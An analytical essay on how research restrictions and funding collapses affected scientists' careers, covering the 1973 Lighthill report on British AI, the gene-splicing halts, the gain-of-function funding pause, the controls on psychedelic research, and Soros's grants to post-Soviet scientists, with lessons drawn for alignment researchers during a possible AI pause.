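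In *What is science for?* (*British Journal for the History of Science*, 2020), Agar argues that the council also guided Lighthill early on, although his report was supposed to be independent. Agar traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) also objected that the council had already published a review by its own computing committee in June 1972, which singled out machine intelligence for more funding. Flowers had personally commissioned Lighthill's report, and it pushed the official plan aside. Michie also wrote that Lighthill asked to see the Edinburgh robot, Freddy, but did not want anyone to switch it on or explain it. Michie was hardly neutral, since he had lost a great deal because of the report.

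### Lighthill's three categories

The council published the report in 1973 with four replies, and Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) brings them together. Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

| Category | Work included | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Reading printed text, translation, factory assembly, proving theorems | Some respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped |
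| B: building robots, and the bridge between A and C | Robots with hands and cameras, and general problem-solving programs | Very disappointing, with no convincing reason to continue |
| C: computer studies of the brain and nervous system | Models of vision, memory, language and learning | Some respectable results, mainly useful to psychology |

Lighthill blamed many of the failures on what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has ten choices at every step of a task. Six steps have a million possible sequences and seven have ten million, so a computer ten times as fast can handle only one more step. Programs could avoid searching every sequence if people gave them enough knowledge about a particular subject. Lighthill concluded that successful programs would be specialised, and that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". He expected work in A to merge with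 engineering, work in C to merge with psychology and biology, and B to lose first its prestige and then its funding.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. He thought it had its own clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that A and C could flourish without it. Michie also disagreed strongly with Lighthill. But the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically accepted Lighthill's conclusions, and Longuet-Higgins, one of the leaders of AI research at Edinburgh, took issue with only one point. He agreed that the main justification for AI was what it could teach people about human thought, but wanted more attention to the brain's software and less to its hardware.

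Researchers in the United States also protested. Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues from four American institutions wrote to Flowers in May 1973. John McCarthy of Stanford debated Lighthill on BBC television that summer. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill listed many authors he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

### How much money did British AI lose?

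Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British projects, so readers can't work out the cuts from it. Michie described a "collapse of funding" and a wholesale shutdown, but gave no total for the cuts.

He wrote that one cut, the end of the Freddy project, came in February 1973, two months before the council published Lighthill's report, though the report had been circulating privately. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) dates Freddy II, a version of the robot that could assemble wooden toys from a heap of parts, to 1973–1976. The team may have lost its main grant but continued on a smaller scale.

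The Edinburgh histories give staff numbers rather than sums of money. Williams and colleagues report that the Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979, but they give no comparable figure for 1973, so we cannot calculate the percentage fall. The four exclude Michie, who had a separate research unit, and probably exclude Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who joined the university's computer scientists that year. If the count was taken after Burstall and Plotkin moved, the department lost a third of its academics in 1979 to another part of the same university.

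Edinburgh's own decisions also caused some of the shrinkage. In 1974 a university committee recommended keeping AI but scrapping the separate departments the university had divided it into. Most of the researchers went into a single new department, and Michie got his unit. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh by letting the university move Michie "to the sidelines". This claim was self-serving, but the feud had begun years before Lighthill got involved.

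Lam (1990), a former civil servant whose article prompted Michie's, thought the report's reputation did more damage than its text. He had served on a government research board and a jury at about the same time, and noticed that both were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. By his account, most officials had never read Lighthill but knew he was against AI, and that was enough to settle doubtful cases. This would explain why the loss of confidence spread to work Lighthill had praised. But Lam was arguing by analogy, and he did not list rejected grants as evidence.

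### Eleven Edinburgh researchers

The table follows eleven researchers who worked or studied at Edinburgh around 1973. A dash means that neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give a reason for the move.

| Researcher | Post in 1973 | Post about 1980 | Reason for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie | Head of the Department of Machine Intelligence | Head of a separate research unit at Edinburgh | The 1974 reorganisation, after a feud that began before the report |
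| Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Head of the Theoretical Psychology Unit | University of Sussex, from 1974 | Chose to leave at the reorganisation; same feud |
| Bernard Meltzer | Head of the Department of Computational Logic | Retired in 1977 | Retirement |
| Rod Burstall | Programming languages, in Michie's department | Computer science at Edinburgh, from 1979 | — |
| Robin Popplestone | Robotics, in Michie's department | Robotics at Edinburgh | Did not leave |
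| Gordon Plotkin | Automated reasoning, in Meltzer's group | Computer science at Edinburgh, from 1979 | — |
| Pat Hayes | Meltzer's group, until about 1973 | University of Essex | — |
| Robert Kowalski | Meltzer's group | Imperial College London, from 1975 | — |
| Robert Boyer | Meltzer's group, until 1973 | SRI, a research institute in California | — |
| J Moore | Meltzer's group, until 1973 | SRI, after three years at Xerox | — |
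| Geoffrey Hinton | Doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins | University of California, San Diego, then Cambridge | Difficulty finding funding in Britain |

Gregory is not in the table because he had left three years before the report. Lighthill said in 1982 that difficulties within Edinburgh's AI group had driven out both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. Lighthill had an interest in blaming their departures on something other than his report, but Howe, who was there, gives much the same account.

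The table over-represents people who succeeded. All eleven are remembered for their research, so anyone who left in 1974 to write commercial software was unlikely to be included. Williams and colleagues name nine people who built Freddy, and only three of them are in the table. One of the other six, Stephen Salter, later became famous for generating electricity from sea waves, which is redirection into a completely different field. Doctoral students and technicians are even harder to trace.

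Michie claimed that there was a "mass exodus" and that most of the displaced researchers found places overseas. In the table, seven of the eleven researchers were still working in Britain in about 1980. Only Boyer and Moore had settled in the United States, while Hinton was moving back and forth. The table doesn't refute Michie, who was writing about young people in particular and said that the most gifted were the most likely to leave. But he didn't say how many left, and the number can't be worked out from these famous cases.

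### Moving to other universities

Three of the eleven went to other British universities. Researchers could do this because the loss of confidence in "AI" still left some departments that might hire them. Sussex already had Sutherland and a strong interest in the study of the mind, which suited Longuet-Higgins. Kowalski took a post in a large computing department in London and continued working on logic.

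These moves kept people in research and in the country, but they broke up Meltzer's group. The group had included Hayes, Kowalski, Plotkin, Boyer, Moore and Alan Bundy, all working on getting computers to reason, and only Plotkin and Bundy stayed at Edinburgh. Kowalski's departure would not have lowered a count of British researchers.

Boyer and Moore left Britain the year the Lighthill report appeared, but they might well have left without it, since both were Americans going home early in their careers. In California they kept working together on the program they had begun in Edinburgh, which could prove mathematical statements about other programs. Their move counts as emigration under the definitions used here, though from their own point of view it was the end of a stay abroad. Kowalski, who was also American, stayed in Britain.

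Hinton is the better example of a British researcher who left because of a lack of money. He finished his doctorate in the late 1970s, held a temporary post at Sussex, and then went to San Diego. He returned to Britain in 1980 to work at a psychology unit in Cambridge, but left for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1982. Even here, Lighthill's responsibility is unclear. Hinton studied neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells. They belong in Lighthill's category C, and Lighthill had called some of the work on them significant. In the 1970s they were unpopular among AI researchers themselves, in the United States as well as in Britain.

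### Working under another name

Burstall and Plotkin left AI but kept much of their subject. Both were interested in the mathematics of programs, such as how to state exactly what a program means, which was also part of computer science. Their move to the computer science department in 1979 was at most a mild redirection, though a historian counting AI papers would have recorded both as leaving the field.

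Logic programming, in which the user writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, also became a separate field. Kowalski had published some of the theory with Donald Kuehner in 1971, and David Warren later built a fast version of the main logic programming language, Prolog, at Edinburgh. Researchers who studied the mind could call their work cognitive science. Longuet-Higgins had founded an interdisciplinary School of Epistemics at Edinburgh in 1969, four years before the report, and it became the university's Centre for Cognitive Science in 1985. So not all of these new names were chosen to hide a connection to a discredited subject.

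The clearest case of relabelling came at the end of the winter. When Britain began paying for AI again in the 1980s, officials called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie thought they chose the name to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He also noticed that it helped some topics more than others. Planning could pass as operations research, the mathematics of organising complex activities, and logic programming needed no justification, but machine learning was hard to fit in. During an AI pause, an alignment researcher who proves that programs behave as specified could probably call her work software engineering, but one who studies whether powerful models deceive their users would find it harder to choose another name.

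The new Edinburgh department protected itself by teaching undergraduates. The earlier groups had taught only postgraduates, which departments with heavy teaching loads resented. The first undergraduate course began in 1974–75, and by 1982 students could take a joint degree in linguistics and AI. Teaching gave the university a reason to keep the department's staff, and it produced people with some training in AI.

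The research that survived did not follow Lighthill's advice very closely. He had dismissed plans for advanced teaching programs as "singularly untimely and unpromising", but children's learning became one of the department's main subjects, and Howe's group developed computer-based lessons for primary and secondary schools. Lighthill meant programs that would write their own lessons in English, which was a harder problem, but a funder who followed his report literally would probably have doubted Howe's lessons too.

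### The American defence cuts

In the United States, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded AI research. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from funding research without a direct connection to a specific military function. Like Bush's stem-cell policy, it restricted one source of money and left the research legal. The amendment applied for only a year, and Congress then softened the wording, but in the 1970s ARPA's managers increasingly wanted projects with a visible military use. Civilian agencies and companies could replace some of the money.

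ARPA also declined to extend its speech understanding programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million. The researchers had hoped for another five years. The programme's best system, Harpy, came from Carnegie Mellon and could recognise sentences using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, as ARPA had required. But the sentences had to follow a narrow grammar, and Harpy was far from useful to a soldier or an office worker.

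The leading researchers' careers varied. James and Janet Baker had left Carnegie Mellon for IBM before the programme ended, and in 1982 they founded their own speech company, Dragon Systems. Victor Lesser, who had worked on another of Carnegie Mellon's speech programs, moved to the University of Massachusetts in 1977 and applied that program's design to other problems. Raj Reddy, who had led Carnegie Mellon's speech research, stayed and became the first director of its Robotics Institute in 1979. His group was still there to do the work when ARPA began funding speech recognition again in the mid-1980s. These are also well-known names, so the same caution applies as to the Edinburgh list.

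Howe thought that Lighthill's report had also damaged confidence in the United States, but less than in Britain. American researchers also had more funders to approach. In Britain the Science Research Council dominated funding, so a scientist who lost its support had few alternatives.

### Who came back for Alvey?

British funding for AI returned with the Alvey programme, launched in 1983. The programme was to spend about £350 million over five years on several areas of computing, including AI, with industry paying part of the cost. Lam credits the revival mainly to Japan, whose ambitious plan for "fifth generation" computers had alarmed other governments. Howe also mentions the practical success of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to tasks such as diagnosing faults. Edinburgh's researchers had contributed to the alarm, because Prolog, a programming language they had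 helped develop, strongly influenced the Japanese plan.

The advisers' attitudes had also changed. In October 1982 Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier, co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill wrote to the council the following month to object.

None of the three people in the table who had gone to America returned for Alvey. Boyer and Moore had moved to the University of Texas in 1981, and Hinton had left Britain for the second time the year before the programme began. Michie had stayed in Britain but did not rejoin Edinburgh's main department. He had accepted early retirement in 1982 and helped found the Turing Institute, an AI research centre in Glasgow, in 1983.

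Alvey and related schemes allowed Edinburgh's AI department to grow from four academic staff to 15. Howe does not say where the 11 new people came from, so a few may have been former AI researchers who had spent the 1970s in other work. British companies were sending the department many requests for technical help, and partly because it was too small to meet the demand, Howe set up a separate institute in July 1983 to handle them. The institute came to employ about 20 technical staff.

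Edinburgh also had to train people, so in 1983 it opened a master's course in knowledge-based systems. For many years the course produced 40 to 50 graduates a year and supplied many of the department's roughly 60 doctoral students. The people who had kept AI going through the 1970s were soon a small minority there.

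## Do researchers come back when a ban or moratorium ends?

AI research at Edinburgh revived in the 1980s mostly with newly trained people, although no rule had ever stopped the older researchers from working. When a ban ends, researchers have a clear moment to return. Three American restrictions, on gene splicing, certain virus experiments and psychedelic drugs, lasted from seven months to more than 20 years.

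### The 1974 halt to gene splicing

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a practical way to make recombinant DNA, which is a piece of DNA from one organism spliced into the DNA of another. Biologists usually put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some worried that a harmless bacterium might become able to cause disease or cancer.

On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had discussed the risks. They could not enforce this, and many scientists objected. Yet everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004).

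About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter, and agreed that the work should resume under strict safety rules. The halt that scientists had agreed to therefore lasted seven months. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts it as two years by including the wait for official permission to restart, because the NIH did not issue its rules until June 1976.

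The halt covered only some experiments, and molecular biologists had plenty of other work. Stern describes several advances from this period. Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard, and Frederick Sanger's group in England, found much faster ways to sequence DNA. At MIT, Har Gobind Khorana's group finished building an artificial gene after nine years. Gilbert went straight from sequencing DNA to gene splicing when the rules allowed it.

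### Tom Maniatis and the Cambridge ban

The best-known departures came later, and the 1974 halt did not cause them. One followed a separate ban in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The NIH rules graded experiments from P1 to P4 by the level of containment they required, and Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* says the council later extended the ban by four months. In February 1977, on the advice of a panel of residents, the council voted to allow work up to P3, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

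While the ban was in force, David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, predicted that many leading researchers would leave Cambridge if it continued. The chairman of Harvard's biology department said he knew of nobody who would. A Harvard historian suspected Baltimore of trying to pressure the panel. Mcginn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, found only one Harvard researcher whom the ban had directly affected, a new assistant professor named Tom Maniatis.

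Maniatis had been about to copy a rabbit gene in bacteria. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he recalled in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track*. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, offered him space at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Five people worked there in a former kitchen and copied the gene before the end of 1976. Maniatis later thought the ban might have helped his career, because at Harvard he would have had to teach and sit on committees.

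In 1977 Tom Maniatis moved again, to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by his old department, he says he was reluctant to go until he read that Cambridge had extended its ban, and that he left a month later. He may remember these events as closer together than they were, since the four-month extension should have begun in October 1976 and he was still in New York that December. The Lasker Foundation says instead that he left because Harvard still had no P3 laboratory, even though the council had lifted the ban.

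Both explanations may be partly right, because the council's permission was of little use without a suitable laboratory. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) reported that Harvard's P3 laboratory opened on 31 October 1978, almost 21 months after the vote. Gilbert's team had spent the previous year using MIT's P3 laboratory. So researchers could do the work in Cambridge in the meantime, though a famous professor probably found it easier to borrow a laboratory than a new assistant professor would have.

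Maniatis decided in 1980 to return to Harvard, partly because the NIH had relaxed its rules, and moved back the following year. Harvard had lost him for about five years, but he had kept doing his research elsewhere in the United States. He is an example of a researcher who moved to get around a local ban rather than one who left the field and came back.

### Experiments in England and France

Gilbert's group went abroad, but only for a month. In 1978 they wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, and the NIH required P4 containment for experiments with natural human genes. Almost all the American laboratories that met this standard belonged to the military, which rarely let outsiders in. That August, Gilbert took a group of students and postdocs to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare research centre.

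The experiment Gilbert's team ran in Britain failed because a trace of rat DNA on their glassware had contaminated the human material, according to Chira (1978) in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*. She says the team chose Britain for its less stringent rules. But in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls that they had to change all their clothes and shower on the way in and out of the laboratory. Access to a secure building seems to have mattered at least as much as lighter regulation.

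Axel Ullrich, a postdoc at UCSF, went to France for the same reason. The drug company Eli Lilly had a laboratory there, and the French rules were slightly looser. He also failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey. Both men had gone to do a particular experiment, not to emigrate.

The new company Genentech avoided the NIH rules, which did not cover synthetic genes, by making the human insulin gene from chemicals. Its scientists could therefore work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco, and in September 1978 they announced that their bacteria had produced human insulin. Stern thinks Genentech's narrow commercial aim also helped, because university laboratories had students to train and broader questions to answer. The rules may have done more to favour one method, and the company that used it, than to drive people out of the field.

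### How quickly gene splicing grew

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the NIH gradually gave up most of its restrictions. The agency eased the rules at the end of 1978 and twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted experiments that used a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which made up about 80% of studies.

The field grew very quickly over the following decades, though the available figures don't include a yearly rate. In 1982, Maniatis and two colleagues published a laboratory manual on copying genes, and it sold more than 200,000 copies. In Cambridge, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research, according to the local news outlet Cambridge Day (2026). Nearly all the people who bought the manual or work at these companies must have been newcomers, because the technique was only about a year old when the halt began and very few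 people had learned it.

This makes the case a poor test of how well specialists survive a halt. Biologists everywhere wanted the new technique, and drug companies and investors began paying for it soon after the rules appeared. Even a badly designed moratorium might have done little lasting harm to such a promising field.

### The pause on virus research

Virologists also began with a voluntary halt. After two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, flu researchers stopped such experiments for about a year from 2012 (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). The US government intervened on 17 October 2014, after several safety incidents at its own laboratories. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the NIH announced that it would provide no new money for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS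 or MERS viruses more dangerous.

According to a Q&A from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the government stopped existing projects that it funded through contracts and asked scientists with grants to pause theirs voluntarily. Scientists who expected to apply to the same agency for their next grant might not have felt very free to refuse. HHS said that only a small subset of ongoing work was affected.

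Officials expected to have a new policy in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but they had not set an end date for the pause. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was to last until the government adopted the new policy, which took until December 2017.

Whether a pause lasts one year or three matters a great deal to junior staff. Suppose a postdoc had joined an affected laboratory in October 2014 on a three-year contract. If she believed the forecast, she might have spent 2015 on preparatory work and waited to start her main experiments. Her contract would have run out two months before the pause ended. If she had known in 2014 how long the pause would last, she could have chosen another project at once.

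Nobody seems to have tracked the staff and students of the affected laboratories, so it is unclear how many had this experience. The scientists' public complaints were mostly about health. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told a government advisory committee that the stop-work order she received also covered monitoring of flu viruses already in circulation. An official replied that the government could grant waivers, according to WGBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

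Most of the affected laboratories could presumably continue other research on the same viruses, so a scientist might have changed projects in 2014 and changed back in 2018 without leaving the laboratory. Even if some scientists did leave, the pause might not have been the reason. Biologists had been arguing publicly about these experiments since 2011, and the controversy might have deterred a young scientist even with a grant.

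### Psychedelic research after 1970

The interruption to psychedelic research lasted much longer. Psychiatrists in the United States and Europe had studied LSD as a possible treatment throughout the 1950s. In 1970 the Controlled Substances Act put LSD and psilocybin, the active chemical in hallucinogenic mushrooms, in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

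The Act still allowed research, but scientists now needed the government's approval to possess the drugs. That approval became almost impossible to get, according to Reynolds in *A brief history of psychedelic research, from LSD to psilocybin*. The National Institute of Mental Health, the main source of grants, also stopped funding studies of the drugs as treatments. Ronald Siegel of UCLA was one of the few people the government allowed to test LSD on humans after 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

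Reynolds writes that the research stopped abruptly after the Act. But Woolfe (2024), in a post on his personal blog, *Psychedelic Research Did Not Stop in the 60s Solely Due to Drug Prohibition*, argues that it had slowed by the mid-1960s and nearly stopped by the end of the decade, because recreational use and alarming news stories had given the drugs a bad name. Roland Griffiths, who directed the psychedelic research centre at Johns Hopkins University, also mainly blamed misuse and sensational press coverage, in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins' 'Risky' Decision Leads to a Psychedelic Renaissance*. If they are right, some of the original researchers had probably left the field before 1970, for reasons other than the Act.

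New studies on people began in the early 1990s. The careers of five people who helped revive the field show how much it depended on newcomers.

William Richards is the clearest example among the five of a researcher who came back. He worked with the first generation of psychedelic researchers, had to wait when the work stopped, and became central to it again decades later.

David Nichols came between the two generations of psychedelic researchers. He began graduate school in 1969, the year before the Act, and earned a doctorate on psychedelics in 1973. "I thought I would work on it for the rest of my life," he told Popular Science in *Why Doctors Can't Give You LSD (But Maybe They Should)* (2013). In the early 1990s, while a chemist at Purdue University, he founded the Heffter Research Institute to raise private money for the field. The institute has since helped pay for many of the modern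 psilocybin trials.

The other three were not among the researchers of the 1960s. In 1993, Charles Grob, a psychiatrist at UCLA, studied the effects of ayahuasca, a psychedelic plant mixture, at the invitation of a Brazilian church that used it as a sacrament. According to Pollan's *How to Change Your Mind*, Grob and Rick Doblin, a campaigner for psychedelic research, also persuaded the US government to approve the first human trial of MDMA. Griffiths and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins planned their first psilocybin study in the late 1990s.

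These five are too few and too well known to show what share of the original researchers returned. Someone who came back only to advise on a single trial would be easy to overlook. But age alone must have kept the share low. A scientist who was 40 in 1970 was 63 when Grob studied ayahuasca, and nearly 70 when Johns Hopkins planned its study. Timothy Leary, the most famous of the early researchers, was 74 in 1994 and worked as a futurist and lecturer. Many others would have left through ordinary turnover.

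Younger scientists also had good reason to stay away. Many experimenters called work with LSD a "career killer", according to Retro Report. Nichols, Grob and Griffiths all held university posts, which probably made the risk easier to take. Even one returning specialist can help newcomers do research. Nichols's institute paid for trials by people who had never worked in the old field.

### Length, end dates and consent

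| Restriction | Who decided | Expected end | Actual length | What happened to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing halt, 1974 | The scientists | After a conference | 7 months, or 23 until the NIH issued its rules | Most could do other work on DNA |
| Cambridge ban, 1976 | City council | 3 months | 7 months | One known departure from Harvard |
| Virus funding pause, 2014 | US government | 2015 | 38 months | Not known |
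| Controls on psychedelics, 1970 | Congress | None | More than 20 years before most new human studies | Mostly newcomers led the revival |

The restriction on psychedelic research lasted the longest, had no expected end, and was imposed without researchers' agreement. The 1974 halt on gene splicing was short and voluntary, and scientists knew what event would end it. Any of these differences could explain why gene-splicing researchers resumed their work and most psychedelic researchers did not. Three cases are too few to show which differences mattered, especially since the middle case has no record of who stayed in the field.

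The Cambridge ban allows a slightly better comparison, because it affected the same field as the 1974 halt and also lasted seven months. Scientists had agreed to the halt, while the council imposed the ban. The ban is the only one of the two known to have led a researcher, Maniatis, to leave his institution. But he could avoid the ban by going to Long Island, whereas the halt applied everywhere. That difference explains his departure at least as well as the lack of consent does.

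Consent may also have affected what came after the halt. Berg believes that scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that this helped them avoid restrictive national laws. Congress considered several bills, including one that would have stopped all the research pending a risk assessment, but passed none of them. But Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to accept limits as a sign that the work must be dangerous. The flu researchers also halted their work voluntarily, but the government imposed its own pause less than two years after theirs ended.

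None of these cases shows what a firm end date would do, because no authority set one and kept to it. The Cambridge ban lasted more than twice as long as the council first said, and the virus pause ran about two years past the forecast. Researchers also could be unable to resume work until well after the formal end. Harvard's scientists had the council's permission in February 1977 but no P3 laboratory of their own until the autumn of 1978. If a government ended an AI pause but then required secure facilities for certain experiments, alignment researchers at universities and small non-profits might wait much longer than those at large companies.

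A promised end date can still influence people while they believe it. Maniatis recalled being reluctant to go to California until Cambridge extended its ban, although he had already spent months working elsewhere. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests watching for departures from alignment teams when a government first extends an AI pause, as well as when the pause begins.

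## Can emergency grants keep specialists in research?

A government or donor could also pay researchers to keep working. The largest such attempt among these cases came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when the financier George Soros and several Western governments paid Soviet scientists to stay in research.

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave this figure in a 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center summarised in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) mentions scientists who earned $7 a month, or even 20 cents. Many scientists went unpaid for a time, and some laboratories had only intermittent water and telephone service.

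### Leaving research and leaving the country

According to Russian government estimates that Ganguli cites, the number of researchers in industry and universities fell by about a third between 1991 and 1993. The number in the Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did most of the country's basic research, fell by only 6.5%. The Academy's true loss may have been larger, because someone could keep a post there while earning a living from other work.

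Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that many leading scientists emigrated and thousands of others left science. *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower* (Schweitzer et al., 2000) reports that tens of thousands of weapons specialists had left their laboratories to work in Russian cities, for example as traders and handymen. A reliable total for emigration is harder to find, but in mathematics, a Soviet strength, just over 1,000 people moved abroad.

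Ganguli's publication records allow a rough comparison of how many scientists left research and how many emigrated. Of 386 scientists who had published only modestly before 1993, about 155 (40%) published nothing from 1994 to 1997, while only about 21 are known to have published from a foreign address after 1993. Some of the 155 were probably still doing research. The group had averaged about four papers in nine years, so if their papers came out at random intervals, nearly a fifth would have published nothing in a given four-year period. After allowing for this, those who stopped outnumbered the known emigrants by about four to one.

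The pattern was different among prominent scientists. Of 1,027 who had published about 35 papers each by 1993, roughly 147 published nothing in the next four years and 113 published from abroad. All 1,027 had received a small grant, which may have kept some of them publishing. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a separate study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that emigrants were younger, more productive, and more often men than those who stayed. Emigration therefore removed a larger share of Russia's research than of its scientists.

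### Soros's $500 grants

In December 1992 Soros announced that he would give $100 million over two years to scientists in the former Soviet Union. He set up the International Science Foundation to distribute it. Under the Soviet system, senior scientists had received the funding and passed some of it to their juniors. Goodman reported in *Noted Researchers Laud Donation To Russian Science* that Soros intended to bypass the senior scientists.

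The foundation's first programme paid $500 each to more than 26,000 scientists in 1993, about $13 million in total. For most of them, $500 was about a year's salary. Applicants needed three papers in recognised journals since 1988. They also had to declare that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had spent no more than three months of that year working abroad, and intended to spend most of 1993 on their research. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money. The foundation began paying within four months of announcing the programme, and did not check what the scientists did afterwards. Many recipients recalled living on the grant.

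A second programme gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share among the members of their research teams.

### Comparing scientists on either side of the threshold

It is usually hard to tell whether a grant helped a scientist or went to someone who would have done well without it. The three-paper rule allowed Ganguli to separate the two. Suppose Olga and Pavel are physicists in Kharkiv who each published two papers between 1989 and 1993. Olga's previous paper appeared in 1988, so she qualifies for a grant, while Pavel's appeared in 1987, so he doesn't. They may otherwise be similar, and neither could have known when the papers came out that the date would matter. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

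Many eligible people never applied, and matching Russian names to publication records produced some errors. As a result, only 26% of the 543 scientists in Olga's position appear to have received the grant, along with 11% of the 386 in Pavel's position. From 1998 to 2002, about 55% of the first group published something, compared with about 50% of the second, a gap of 6 percentage points before rounding. If the whole gap came from the extra 15% who had grants, each grant raised a scientist's chance of still publishing by 6 ÷ 0.15, or 40 percentage points.

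Ganguli's main estimates follow the same logic but use a larger sample of 2,602 people and include earlier and later papers. An asterisk marks results too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | Those who just missed the threshold | Effect of a grant | Effect in Moscow | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | +1.4* | +3.6 |
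| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points* | −54 points* | +38 points |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | −5 points* | +62 points |
| Publishing from abroad, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points* | −32 points | +4 points* |

The grant more than doubled the number of papers a scientist published over the nine years. When Ganguli moved the threshold to four papers, where it should have made no difference, the effect disappeared, which suggests the method works.

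The effect on staying in research is probably real, but the 41-point estimate is imprecise because it is scaled up from a small gap between two groups. The plausible range runs from below 10 points to above 70. In a simpler difference-in-differences comparison, which ignores who received the money, being eligible raised the number of papers by about 20% a year.

The emigration result is weaker still. Only about 10% of the comparison group published from abroad, so a grant could hardly have cut emigration by 32 percentage points unless the Moscow recipients were unusually likely to leave. The grant may have discouraged emigration from Moscow, but the estimate is too large to be credible. In the summary of the published version of *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), Ganguli reports lasting effects on publishing and staying in science but does not mention emigration.

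Surprisingly, one year's pay in 1993 still mattered in 2002. Perhaps it supported scientists through the worst years, until they could support themselves. The grant may also have led them to expect more foreign money, and some probably received it, since the foundation ran eight other programmes before it closed.

The results apply to established scientists. Those near the threshold had typically published their first paper 17 years earlier, and the three-paper rule excluded most early-career scientists. Ganguli does not report separate effects by age.

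### Did the team grants encourage people to leave?

Ganguli found that the $1,000 team grants had a different effect. Team leaders who won them published about 8% more than similar scientists who did not, and were more likely to emigrate. Among those still publishing, 21% of the winners later published from abroad, compared with 15.5% of the others. The winners already had slightly better publication records, which may explain some of the difference. But a team that kept producing papers would also have made its leader more attractive to a foreign university.

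Junior members seem to have benefited only briefly. The foundation's surviving files don't list them, so Ganguli looked at 456 people, probably young, who had written their first paper with a team leader in 1992 or 1993. Those whose leader won a grant were 12 percentage points more likely to publish in the next four years, but no more likely to publish after that.

More contact with foreign laboratories does not always lead to emigration. *Money to move* (Baruffaldi et al., 2020) found that Swiss grants for research abroad lengthened scientists' stays without making them more likely to emigrate permanently. But these scientists had a well-funded system to return to, so the result may not hold where research at home is poorly funded.

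### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

Western governments worried most about the scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid these scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, used a 2002–2003 survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes to find out whether Western grants had this effect. About 21% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Each group made up half the sample, so these shares imply a total of 18.5%. The difference from 21% suggests that the figures do not all have the same base.

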